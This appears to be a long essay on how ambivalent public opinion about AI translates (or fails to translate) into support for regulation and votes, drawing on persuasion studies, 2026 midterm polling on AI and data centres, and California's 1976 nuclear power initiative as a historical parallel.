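Opinion in a town like Ashford should be easy to shift, because people don't review everything they know before answering a question. They rely on whatever considerations come to mind, meaning the facts, feelings and memories that bear on the question. If all of a person's considerations favor the same answer, it doesn't matter which ones she thinks of. If she is ambivalent, a news story about a cancer drug or a round of layoffs may decide her answer that day. Campaigners count on this when they use framing, which means presenting the same issue in terms of different considerations, as when supporters of nuclear power present it as climate policy.

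In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven describes a small survey from October 2025 that asked 500 American adults whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about. Among people who had thought only of effects on individuals, such as saving time, 62 percent agreed and 10 percent disagreed. Among the 36 percent who had also considered society, 31 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed. But people who already dislike AI may be quicker to think of its social harms, so the survey can't show that what people considered caused their answers.

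### Do ambivalent people yield more easily?

*The role of attitudinal ambivalence in susceptibility to consensus information* (Hodson, Maio and Esses, 2001) found that information about other people's opinions can influence people with mixed views on social welfare. Participants reported their attitudes to welfare and watched a videotaped debate between a supporter and an opponent. They then saw which debater other participants had supposedly preferred. Ambivalent people gave opinions on welfare that agreed with those of their supposed peers, while people low in ambivalence gave opinions that went against them. The researchers also examined nine other properties of people's attitudes, and none had this effect independently of ambivalence. A newspaper report that a large majority supports AI rules may therefore win over some ambivalent readers.

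Ambivalent people may also care less about who is speaking. In *Attitudinal Ambivalence and Openness to Persuasion* (2007), Zemborain and Johar asked 77 Columbia University students to rate the good and bad sides of Dennis Kucinich, a little-known presidential candidate. The students then imagined hearing either praise or criticism of him, from a friend or on the radio, and rated him from −3 to 3. Ambivalent students rated him higher after praise than after criticism, by 2.6 points when it came from a friend and 2.1 points when it came from the radio. Among less ambivalent students, the gap was 1.2 points for the radio, and there was no reliable gap for the friend. The sizes of these gaps are very rough because each group had only about ten students. Zemborain and Johar expect this pattern only while people are still forming an impression and don't know much, as is true of many people with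 AI.

Ambivalence seems to make people more receptive to direct arguments too. Ng, Hynie and MacDonald (2012) describe a study by Armitage and Conner in which hospital workers read either a case for low-fat diets or basic information about them. The case for the diets influenced only the highly ambivalent workers. One reason may be that mixed feelings are unpleasant. According to DeMarree et al. (2014), people who want to be rid of them pay careful attention to information that might help.

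### Mixed views and stable answers

If ambivalent people are easier to persuade, their opinions should change more from month to month, but the evidence conflicts. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020), in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, cite two studies that found ambivalent opinions less stable and three that did not. They argue that the results differ because the effect of ambivalence depends on how sure people are of their opinions.

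To test this, they used a telephone survey of registered voters in Florida, who said in early 1999 and again that June whether they were "pro-choice" or "pro-life" on abortion. Of the 418 who answered both times, 25 percent changed their answer. In the first interview, voters had also rated, on five-point scales, whether they had mixed feelings about abortion and whether their views were "absolutely correct". The researchers' model, leaving out age, gender, education and ideology, is

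log-odds of changing = constant + 0.26A − 0.13C + 0.15(A × C)

where A is mixed feelings and C is certainty, each measured from its average. The odds are the chance of changing divided by the chance of not changing. The last term makes the effect of mixed feelings depend on certainty. For voters who were as sure as the scale allowed, C is about 1.1, so each extra point of mixed feelings adds 0.43 to the log-odds and multiplies the odds by about 1.5. Among these very sure voters, someone who strongly agreed that she had mixed feelings had between five and six times the odds of changing her answer as someone who strongly disagreed. Among relatively unsure voters, mixed feelings made no detectable difference.

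A person can be sure of her answer and still change it later. Luttrell and colleagues suggest this is because certainty makes people trust whatever comes to mind. Someone whose reactions are all favourable would therefore give the same answer each time, but someone with mixed reactions may trust a favourable one in February and an unfavourable one in June. She can do this without feeling torn. In the Florida data, certainty did not change the effect of feeling torn.

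A single question can't show whether a voter who answered differently in a later interview had changed her mind or still held the same mix of views. In the team's earlier studies of students, certainty made mixed attitudes significantly less stable. The Florida voters showed the same tendency, but it was weak enough to be due to chance.

For AI, this suggests that some of the best-informed people may give some of the least predictable answers. A daily user who has thought hard about AI and concluded that it does as much good as harm could be quite sure of that and still support a licensing law one month and oppose it the next. Alvarez and Brehm likewise argue that information does not make ambivalent people more predictable.

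*In two minds* (Webb, 2025) proposes that mixed feelings can make people reason carefully, but that people who find the conflict uncomfortable may escape it by exaggerating one side. Webb expects this to happen more often when people have too much information, feel pressure to decide, or face stigma for being undecided. If she is right, showing people both sides of the argument about AI could turn some of those in the middle into partisans. Her article offers this as a theory for others to test. The nearest evidence on AI points the other way, since the political statements that Battiston and colleagues showed people in three countries reduced support for the one-sided petitions. But those people read one short text in private, without the pressures Webb describes.

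### Good and bad news about AI and the environment

Most experiments on AI messages find large changes in what people believe and much smaller ones in what they want the government to do. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive message, a negative message or nothing. The positive message was that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050. The negative one was that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Half the readers of each message saw it attributed to a scientist and half to a news report, but the source made almost no difference.

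People answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how far each message moved the average answer, compared with people who read no message. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant by the researchers' test.

| Opinion | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | +1.8* | −10.5 |
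| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | −4.2* | +5.4 |
| Government should subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| I would prefer an AI thermostat to an ordinary one | +11.2 | +2.3* |
| I will use chatbots more | −0.6* | −9.3 |

According to the paper's summary, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the 4.2-point drop could be due to chance. Even the rise after negative messages is only borderline significant. Brodeur and colleagues predicted a rise in advance and tested only for that. In a test for change in either direction, the result would fall just short of the usual threshold.

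Support for stricter rules moved only about a fifth as far as beliefs about the environment. It averaged 42 among people who had read nothing, about 37 after the positive message and about 47 after the negative one, so the average reader of either message still wanted stricter rules. The positive message had a much clearer effect on subsidies and thermostats. This partly supports the idea that hope mainly affects whether people want to use AI, while fear mainly affects whether they want it controlled, although the positive message didn't make people expect to use chatbots more. The match between message and question also matters, since the positive message and the subsidy were both about energy use in buildings.

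Bad news also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity, while good news had no clear effect on them. Battiston and colleagues' results suggest a similar imbalance. The balanced statement raised demand for political intervention by 4 points. If people had given both sides equal weight, the increase should have been about 2 points, halfway between the effects of the optimistic and pessimistic statements. The balanced statement also made people more likely to mention job losses and 2.9 points more likely to give pro-market arguments, as one would expect if it brought both sides to mind.

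### Warnings of catastrophe

Some critics argue that the debate on AI and extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with three experiments on 10,800 people in the US and the UK between February and June 2024. Participants saw five news headlines, with opening lines, about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. A control group saw none.

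Headlines about catastrophe strengthened people's belief that AI could cause one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment they seemed to make people rate those harms as less serious, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the third and largest experiment found no such drop. Whatever they had read, people thought present harms more likely than catastrophe. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that talk of catastrophe could still distract regulators and funders, even if it doesn't distract the public.

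Longer warnings seem to have broader effects. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI and answer questions before and after. Afterward, readers saw AI's effect on society as less positive and were less confident that testing can make AI safe. Their views on whether users or companies are responsible for AI's harms changed little or not at all. Another 718 people read a neutral article, and it made little difference whether the article described AI in human terms, as something that thinks and decides. The content of a message probably matters more than this kind of wording.

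The drop in confidence in testing could matter for policy, because people with both hopes and fears can easily accept mandatory testing. If a warning convinces them that tests don't work, they may prefer a halt or give up on rules altogether. But Hou and colleagues didn't ask about laws, and they asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which may account for some of the drop.

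The largest shift appears in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). After a talk and discussion at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 percent to 70 percent. There was no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such a talk are unlikely to be typical. People who already knew the subject well moved less, as one would expect if the talk mainly reduced uncertainty rather than ambivalence, which information should do less to settle.

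### Warnings of job loss

Job loss worries more people than extinction does, but warnings about job loss have not reliably changed what people want from government. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. Some participants read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. ScienceBlog reports that people who read a forecast expected automation a little sooner, but their support for policies such as retraining or a basic income barely changed.

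Battiston and colleagues' warning about jobs also did no more to raise support for redistribution than their optimistic statement did. The warnings in both experiments were about workers in general. Someone may accept that AI will replace legal clerks and teachers without expecting it to replace her, and then the forecast gives her little reason to want a new policy.

### Messages that people say would move them

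Campaigners often test messages by asking people which ones they find persuasive. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced.

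These rankings reflect what people would rather hear about. A message that ranks last can still change minds, as the headlines about catastrophe did in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The survey dates from October 2025, before the public argument of autumn 2026 over slowing AI down, so the theme may do better now.

For the UK AI Compass, Stone had people use a dial to rate, moment by moment, how persuasive five policy messages were on a scale from 0 to 100. Messages on protecting copyright, investing in infrastructure and safeguarding workers scored between 71 and 76. The best-rated messages named who was responsible, described a concrete consequence and proposed a remedy. A message that offered hope without saying who would deliver it did well at first, but its appeal "collapsed on reflection" and it split people by party.

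The two groups of voters who responded best to messages that named a culprit and a remedy already supported stronger AI laws almost unanimously, by 96 and 94 percent. Their high ratings may only mean that they agreed with the messages. The ratings would also make sense if ambivalent people need an answer to their fears before they can act on their hopes.

### How large, how lasting and for whom

A short message can change beliefs about AI by a tenth or more of the scale, as the environmental messages did. Support for regulation usually moves by a few points, too little to overturn the large majorities for it but enough to decide a close question, such as whether the British health service should share patient records. The studies by Brodeur, Hoes, Hou and their colleagues all measured opinions right after people read the messages, so they can't show whether the changes last.

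If a message changes people's answers but the change fades within weeks, they may have mixed feelings. The message may have brought one side to mind until something else brought up the other. But the change could also fade because people forgot the message, or because they had only told researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

None of these AI experiments measured ambivalence before showing people the messages. Hoes and Gilardi did ask about risks and benefits separately, but only after people had read the headlines. The published averages can therefore hide very different reactions. If a share a of the public is ambivalent, then

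average shift = a × (shift among ambivalent people) + (1 − a) × (shift among everyone else)

Suppose a third of Brodeur and colleagues' participants were ambivalent. The average rise of 5.4 points in support for rules could mean that everyone moved by 5.4 points, or that ambivalent people moved by about 16 and nobody else moved. If the others moved 3 points in the opposite direction, like the less ambivalent people in the welfare experiment, ambivalent people must have moved by about 22.

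Battiston and colleagues' one-sided statements mostly affected people who had started out believing the opposite. This fits the theory poorly, because such people weren't ambivalent. They may move more because the message gives them a consideration they lacked, while an ambivalent person has already heard both sides. They also have more room to move than people who already agree, since a firm pessimist can hardly become more pessimistic. Either way, a message may create mixed views as often as it pushes people with mixed views to one side.

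These experiments also provide little evidence about what happens when political parties take sides. Battiston and colleagues attributed their statements to an invented politician, and Brodeur and colleagues compared only scientists with journalists. The older studies suggest that an ambivalent voter might follow her friends or the apparent majority. If the Republican and Democratic parties adopt opposing positions on AI, their ambivalent voters may therefore come to disagree with each other, even if they started with the same hopes and fears.

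## What turns support into votes

A lawmaker has little reason to care that support for AI rules has risen by five points unless some of those people will vote on it. Suppose a woman wants a law requiring outside tests of new AI systems, and two candidates, A and B, are running for Congress in her district. A rough formula for how strongly the law pulls her towards A is

pull = w × (a − b)

where w is how much she cares about the law compared with everything else she wants from Congress, a is the chance, in her view, that the law will pass and work if A wins, and b is the same chance if B wins. Her priorities determine w. Her trust in regulators affects both a and b, and the gap between them depends on whether she sees a difference between the parties.

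Suppose a voter gives an AI law a weight of 10, and sees a 60 percent chance of getting a law that works under one candidate and a 20 percent chance under the other. The law's pull on her vote is the weight times the difference between the chances, which is 4. If she decides that any regulator would fail half the time, the chances fall to 30 and 10 percent and the pull falls to 2. If both candidates promise the law and she believes them equally, the pull is zero, however much she cares. Few voters do this calculation, but it helps explain how a very popular law can win nobody any votes.

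### How high AI ranks

AI quickly became a higher priority for Americans in 2026. Navigator Research asks people to pick the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus. The share who picked AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October. No other issue grew as much that year. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes but still far below health care (41 percent), jobs and the economy (44 percent), and inflation and the cost of living (61 percent).

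Asking people for their top five issues can produce a high share for an issue that few of them put first. If everyone names five, the shares add up to 500 percent, so AI's 21 percent is about 4 percent of all mentions. When NBC News asked in October for the single most important issue facing the country, a similar share, 3 percent, named AI data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

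### One percent or 56 percent

After the November 2026 midterm elections, two very different figures circulated for how much AI had mattered. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a webinar that AI was "the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, passed on the headline "56% Cite AI in Vote" in EPIC's *Tech Insider* (2026).

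AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The headline doesn't identify the question, but it probably refers to the exit polls, which are interviews with people who have just voted. Reason describes the same result as a majority of voters calling data centres crucial or a major factor.

| Poll | What people were asked | Subject | Share |
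|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, early October | Five issues for the president and Congress | AI | 21% |
| NBC News, October, in Reason | The most important issue facing the country | AI data centres | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election, in Mills | What drove their vote | AI | 1% |
| Exit polls, in CBS News | How big a factor the issue was in their vote | AI data centres | Over half |

Most of the gap comes from whether the question makes voters choose between issues. The exit polls let a voter call data centres a major factor and then say the same of prices and the president. Buchanan's word "option" suggests that people chose one item from a list. If 100 voters all cared most about prices and second most about data centres, all of them could call data centres a major factor, but none would name data centres as what drove their vote.

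Part of the difference may be that voters who blame a data centre for their electricity bills don't think of themselves as voting on AI. This can't be the main explanation, though, because almost as few people chose data centres as chose AI when NBC asked for a single issue.

Buchanan's party had reason to play the issue down, since Republicans had just lost heavily, and Cygnal's *Poll* (2026) had itself listed data centres in August among the forces shaping the electorate. But the NBC figure makes his 1 percent believable. Given the questions asked, the 1 percent is a reason not to build a campaign on AI alone, and the 56 percent is a reason not to ignore local anger about a data centre.

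Cygnal's respondents also showed that support can be broad but shallow. Asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, according to Mills. They wanted something done about AI but hadn't based their votes on it.

### Why data centres and not testing laws

Data centres got further in the campaign than any other AI issue, probably because people connect them to the cost of living, which they already ranked high. In a post-election survey by Hart Research, voters in battleground districts blamed data centres more than any other factor for worsening energy prices, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power, which released the survey, campaigns for clean energy and has an interest in the result. But Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours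 data centres, also argues that anger about them feeds broader anger about prices. If so, some voters who named the cost of living as their top issue were partly thinking about AI.

Mixed feelings also matter less when the issue is a local data centre. A licensing law could take away some of the benefits an ambivalent person hopes for, but she gives up very little by opposing a data centre down the road. The drawbacks are local, while she gets the benefits, including her chatbot, whether or not the company builds it there. Buchanan described telling focus groups that data centres help to run GPS and Netflix. Some participants replied that those services "seem to be working pretty fine for me right now" and asked why anyone needed more.

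This makes data centre votes a poor guide to demand for other AI rules. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said at the same webinar that voters felt the world was slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about one specific thing. Banning a data centre is one way to act on that feeling, but a legislator can't infer from a ban whether voters would also punish her for opposing safety tests.

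### What mixed feelings do to participation

People with mixed feelings usually take less part in politics. The more ambivalent people are about the candidates, the less likely they are to vote, according to The Conversation's *People ambivalent about political issues support violence more*. If the same is true of ambivalence about issues, a public with mixed feelings about AI would produce less political demand for regulation than its support for rules suggests.

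One survey about AI points the other way, though it didn't measure ambivalence. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) surveyed 2,840 registered voters and checked commercial voter files to see who had voted in 2024. Of those who had, 59 percent wanted significant regulation, compared with 50 percent of those who hadn't. The figure was 71 percent among people who had voted in a primary. Voters were also a little less likely than non-voters to think that AI's benefits outweigh its harms (47 percent against 52).

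Verasight concludes that polls of the whole public may understate the pressure on politicians. That seems right, because legislators answer to the people who turn out, but it doesn't mean that wanting AI rules makes anyone vote. Age could account for both, since older people vote more, and in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study people over 65 also agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation. Verasight also made everyone choose between benefits and harms, with no middle answer, so we can't tell from its figures whether people with mixed feelings stayed home.

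Siev and Petty (2024), in *Ambivalent attitudes promote support for extreme political actions*, propose that mixed feelings make ordinary political acts less attractive and extreme ones more attractive. They tested this in six studies with a total of 13,055 people.

The first study used two national surveys of Americans from 2019 and 2020, with 6,538 people. Siev and Petty computed each person's ambivalence about the parties from separate ratings, much as the Griffin formula does. More ambivalent people were less likely to intend to vote and slightly more likely to support violence on behalf of their own party. Both associations remained after accounting for age, education, ideology and interest in politics.

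The second study pooled 19 earlier samples from the same researchers, with 5,082 participants in total. Participants said how conflicted they felt about their political ideology or their position on an issue such as abortion, gun control or COVID-19 rules, and then how willing they were to take various actions in support of that position. A separate group rated how extreme each action was from 1 to 7. Voting for a like-minded candidate was rated 1.92, donating money 2.72, trying to get an opponent fired 5.24 and committing violence 6.58. People who felt more conflicted were less willing to take the moderate actions and more willing to take the extreme ones.

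The smaller studies dealt with the explanation:

- With 244 people in relationships, political ambivalence predicted willingness to take extreme action for one's politics but not for one's partner. People who simply tick odd answers should have done so for both.
- Among 374 people, those who were more ambivalent felt more uncomfortable about their views, and this discomfort helped to account for their support for violence.
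- Another 250 people could commit possible raffle winnings to real environmental organisations known for extreme tactics, which brought some actual money into it.
- In an experiment with 567 people, the effect appeared when people thought that their mixed feelings were justified and faded when the researchers led them to think the opposite.

Siev and Petty take the last result to mean that people seem to be making up for the conflict rather than trying to get rid of it, as someone unsure of her commitment might do something dramatic to prove it to herself. If people were trying to get rid of the conflict, reassurance that it was reasonable should have calmed them.

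Ambivalence may have a much smaller effect on extreme acts than the headline numbers suggest. A respondent who answers near the middle of every scale will look ambivalent, less willing than most to vote and more open than most to violence, even if none of this is true of her. To account for this, Siev and Petty adjusted for each person's tendency to give middling or high answers. In their second study, the coefficient linking ambivalence to more extreme acts fell from 0.51 to 0.16 after the adjustment, while the one for moderate acts hardly changed (−0.21 before, −0.25 after). They had to leave out six samples for this check, which may account for some of the drop. The evidence that ambivalence discourages ordinary participation therefore looks more robust than the evidence that it encourages extreme acts. Average willingness to commit violence was also very low, at 1.67, compared with 6.11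 for voting.

None of the six studies was about AI. If the pattern carries over, someone who wants AI development to slow down but feels torn about it might skip a primary and still give money to a group that blockades a building site. Lawmakers would then see less of this support in elections than polls suggest, and more of it elsewhere. People with mixed feelings may also keep quiet about their doubts. In PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the surprising cost of political ambivalence*, Siev said that everyday social life may reward people for voicing one-sided opinions and discourage them from voicing mixed ones.

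### Wanting rules and doubting the regulator

Americans are split over whether the US can regulate AI effectively. In March 2025, 44 percent had some or a lot of trust in it to do so and 47 percent had little or none, according to the Pew Research Center analysis *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). Trust was higher among Republicans (54 percent) than among Democrats (36 percent).

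The answers are probably in large part about President Trump, who had been back in office for two months. Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI (54 percent) much more than they trusted the United States, while only a third of Republicans trusted the EU. Under a Democratic president, the two parties' levels of trust in the United States might well swap. For now, Democratic voters want AI rules more than Republican voters do but are less likely to expect the federal government to write good ones. In the formula, many people with a high w put a and b close to zero.

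Navigator Research asked Americans whom they would trust instead and let them choose three from a list, but no option got a majority. Forty-eight percent chose independent experts outside both government and the AI industry, 33 percent a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, 21 percent AI companies and 21 percent an international organisation. Seventeen percent trusted nobody on the list.

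Independent experts are the most popular choice to regulate AI, but also the hardest to write into law. Congress would have to give them powers and a budget, and politicians would have a say in who they were, so some voters would stop thinking of them as independent. A bill has to name a regulator, and any choice will lose the support of some people who want regulation. Opponents can then argue against the chosen agency without arguing against rules.

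People who distrust technology companies tend to want more AI regulation, and trust in government made no clear difference to support in Lundgren and Tallberg's study. Someone who distrusts both may therefore support regulation in a poll as much as someone who trusts the government, but do less to bring it about because she expects little from it. The last part is an inference, since none of these pollsters asked people whether doubts about the regulator would keep them from voting on the issue.

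The people most likely to vote are more suspicious of the companies. In Verasight's survey, 37 percent of confirmed primary voters wanted the companies to be primarily responsible for AI safety, compared with 46 percent of other respondents, and 31 percent preferred an independent body, compared with 23 percent. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, said at the webinar that he thinks some AI leaders ask for regulation while hoping for very little of it.

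Distrust may also push people towards rules that are easy to check. A testing law works only if competent people run the tests and honest people interpret the results, but anyone can see, without trusting an inspector, whether a data centre has been built. This may be another reason why voters have acted on data centres and not on testing, and why a public that doubts its government might prefer an outright ban to a careful licensing system.

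### Is AI becoming a party issue?

In June 2025, 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Anderson and Bishop. But the Democratic share had risen from 31 percent in 2021 and 46 percent in 2023, while the Republican share had fallen by nine points since 2023. If both trends continued, Democrats would be clearly more worried than Republicans by the autumn of 2026, and other pollsters have found that they are.

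| Question and date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the US to regulate AI, March 2025 (Anderson and Bishop) | 36% | 54% |
| More concerned than excited, June 2025 (Anderson and Bishop) | 51% | 50% |
| Government has done too little on AI, February to March 2026 (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 77% | 53% |
| Want significant regulation, published April 2026 (Verasight) | 65% | 54% |
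| More anxious than hopeful, October 2026 (Navigator Research) | 46% | 34% |
| Want more regulation, October 2026 (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% |

The polls' wording differs too much for the table to prove a trend. The table does show that Democrats are keener on rules, but that most Republicans want them too in every poll that covered the question. Few other national issues in the US follow this pattern.

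Before the campaign, voters saw less difference between the politicians on AI regulation than on other issues, but the partisan gap was still large. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 24 percent answered "about the same", the highest share for any of the eight. Among Democrats, 73 percent thought Harris would have done better, compared with 8 percent of Republicans. That 65-point gap was the smallest in the survey; on immigration, inflation and the economy it was 75 or 76. Many people probably know little about either politician's AI policy and answered based on which one they like.

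By September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters, 64 percent of whom wanted government regulation of AI. In Labow's figures, by contrast, the parties were almost level on AI and more adults trusted neither. The two polls sampled different groups, likely voters and all adults, and a question that offers "neither" will shrink any lead. Some of the Democrats' advantage also had little to do with AI, since Rasmussen Reports found them ahead on national security in the same weeks and eight points ahead in the race for Congress.

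The strongest evidence that AI is becoming partisan comes from data centres. In a July poll for Politico, 53 percent of Harris voters and 33 percent of Trump voters opposed one within three miles of their home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. In August Trump was defending the industry, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*. Neither party had an edge on data centres in August, but by Election Day battleground voters preferred Democrats on the issue by 21 points in the Hart Research survey. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic) and found the parties' averages close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

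Newsweek adds that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI "boosters". We can't tell whether this hurt them without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. Reason cites contrary evidence from an analysis posted on X, in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, though they may have used the issue in harder races. Reason's own explanation is that Republican candidates had also turned against data centres, so a Democrat gained little by attacking them. In that case, a and b are equal and the pull is zero. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) did find candidates of both parties running advertisements about data centres.

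Voters therefore seem to be dividing by party more over whom to credit and blame for AI than over what they want done about it. In the short run this could help advocates of regulation, because voters who see a difference between the parties can vote on the issue. Matthew Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, thought in the spring that either party could still win those voters over. The later risk is that AI rules become a Democratic cause. Republicans who now want the rules would then have to choose between them and their party, and those with mixed feelings about AI already have some reason to side with the party.

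The exit polls suggest that most voters would stay with their party even if they disagreed with it about data centres. Most Republicans told CBS News that they opposed a data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Voters didn't have to choose between their party and their view on data centres where the question appeared on the ballot by itself. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for limits.

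## Nuclear power: bans rejected, conditions accepted

Ballots on data centres let Americans decide about a technology without choosing a party. From the 1970s to the 1990s, voters in several places decided about nuclear power in the same way, on a much larger scale. Many of them wanted the electricity but feared accidents and radioactive waste, so their votes help to show what people with mixed feelings do when they decide on an actual law. Majorities in California, Sweden and Switzerland refused to close working plants quickly. The limits that passed applied mainly to plants that nobody had started to build.

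### Proposition 15

Californians can put a law to a public vote by collecting enough signatures. In 1976 critics of nuclear power used this right to propose Proposition 15, the Nuclear Power Plants Initiative, which set two conditions for nuclear plants in the state. First, the federal cap of $560 million on the industry's liability for any one accident would have to be lifted so that victims could claim full compensation. Second, the state legislature would have to find, by a two-thirds vote, that the plants' safety systems worked and that operators could store the waste with no reasonable chance of a leak.

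Supporters called these conditions safety rules, while opponents called them a disguised halt to nuclear power, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976). The timetable gave the opponents a strong case. If the liability cap was still in place after a year, existing plants would have to run at no more than 60 percent of capacity. If the legislature had not confirmed their safety after five years, they would have to give up another tenth of their capacity every year. Unless both conditions were met, construction of new plants would end by June 1979 and the last working plant would close by June 1987. Congress was unlikely to repeal the cap, since it had just passed amendments to the liability law by an overwhelming majority. A voter who wanted nuclear power with strict safeguards therefore had good reason to think that a yes vote would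 end nuclear power in California.

California voters couldn't simply follow the experts on the nuclear power initiative, because a Nobel laureate had signed the official ballot argument on each side, Harold Urey for it and Robert Hofstadter against it. On June 8, 1976, 67.5 percent voted no, according to *Nuclear Power Plants*, a record in UC Law SF's archive of California ballot measures.

The utility Pacific Gas and Electric concluded that voters had found the initiative too drastic, though it had an obvious interest in that reading. In *California's Proposition 15*, the company noted that the campaign against the measure had stressed higher costs, lost jobs and the closure of existing plants. Money is another possible explanation for the defeat, since utilities and manufacturers had about $7 million to spend and the initiative's supporters about $1 million.

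### The laws that passed instead

On June 2, six days before the vote, the California legislature enacted three milder bills. One made new nuclear plants wait until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had identified a technology for reprocessing spent fuel (recovering usable material from it). Another made them wait for a way to dispose of highly radioactive waste. The third only ordered a study of building reactors underground. Plants already running or substantially built were exempt.

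The Environmental Law Reporter called the laws a "middle choice" for people who wanted some reassessment of nuclear energy but found the initiative too ambitious, and suggested that the laws may have convinced many undecided voters to reject Proposition 15. That is plausible, but Californians never voted on the milder laws. The episode shows what legislators thought an uneasy public would accept, which is weaker evidence of public opinion than a ballot.

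The condition on waste proved much stricter than it looked. The law requires "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste", approved by the federal government. In 2020 the moratorium was still in place because no such solution had been approved, according to the California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020). The legislature had rejected closing existing plants, but its condition had blocked new ones for decades.

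Two utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978, arguing that federal law preempted, or overrode, the state's law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the federal government alone regulates nuclear safety, while states decide economic questions such as whether they need another power plant and what kind it should be. A district court sided with the utilities, but an appeals court upheld the waste condition, and so did the U.S. Supreme Court in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983).

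The justices accepted California's argument that the law had an economic purpose. If a plant has nowhere to send its spent fuel, its storage pools may fill up and force it to shut down, which makes it a risky investment. If the state had defended the law as protection against radiation, it would have been regulating in a field that Congress had reserved for the federal government. The justices didn't rule on a separate condition about temporary storage, because nobody yet knew whether the energy commission would use it to block a plant.

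Both sides have since sought to change the waste condition. In 2015 campaigners tried to extend it to Diablo Canyon, a plant already running, but did not collect enough signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *California Nuclear Waste Regulation Initiative (2016)*. Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) reports that some Californians now want to lift the moratorium altogether, which one opponent attributed partly to people who need power for AI data centres. Ralph Cavanagh, who had worked on the state's legal brief in the 1983 case, told the same outlet that no California utility had shown the slightest interest in building more plants at that cost. The moratorium may therefore have little effect on whether new plants are built.

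### What Californians knew and feared

To study why Californians voted as they did, the research organisation RAND interviewed a panel of more than 1,000 adults more than once (Hensler and Hensler, 1979, *Evaluating nuclear power*). Most knew very little about nuclear plants, and what they knew had almost nothing to do with whether they liked nuclear power.

Opponents held a consistent set of beliefs about how risky the plants were. People's views of nuclear power were most closely related to whether they believed radioactive waste would harm future generations. So the legislature had attached its condition to the worry that mattered most, although the state's lawyers later had to defend the law on cost grounds.

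These findings don't prove that Californians were ambivalent. Alvarez and Brehm test whether knowledge makes opinions more predictable, whereas RAND found that knowledge didn't make them more or less favourable. Someone can learn a lot about reactors and still be torn or firmly opposed. Not everyone who voted no was torn between the benefits and the risks, either. *Evaluating nuclear power*, the RAND study's final report, found that two-thirds of the public supported continued nuclear development through 1978 and voted that way.

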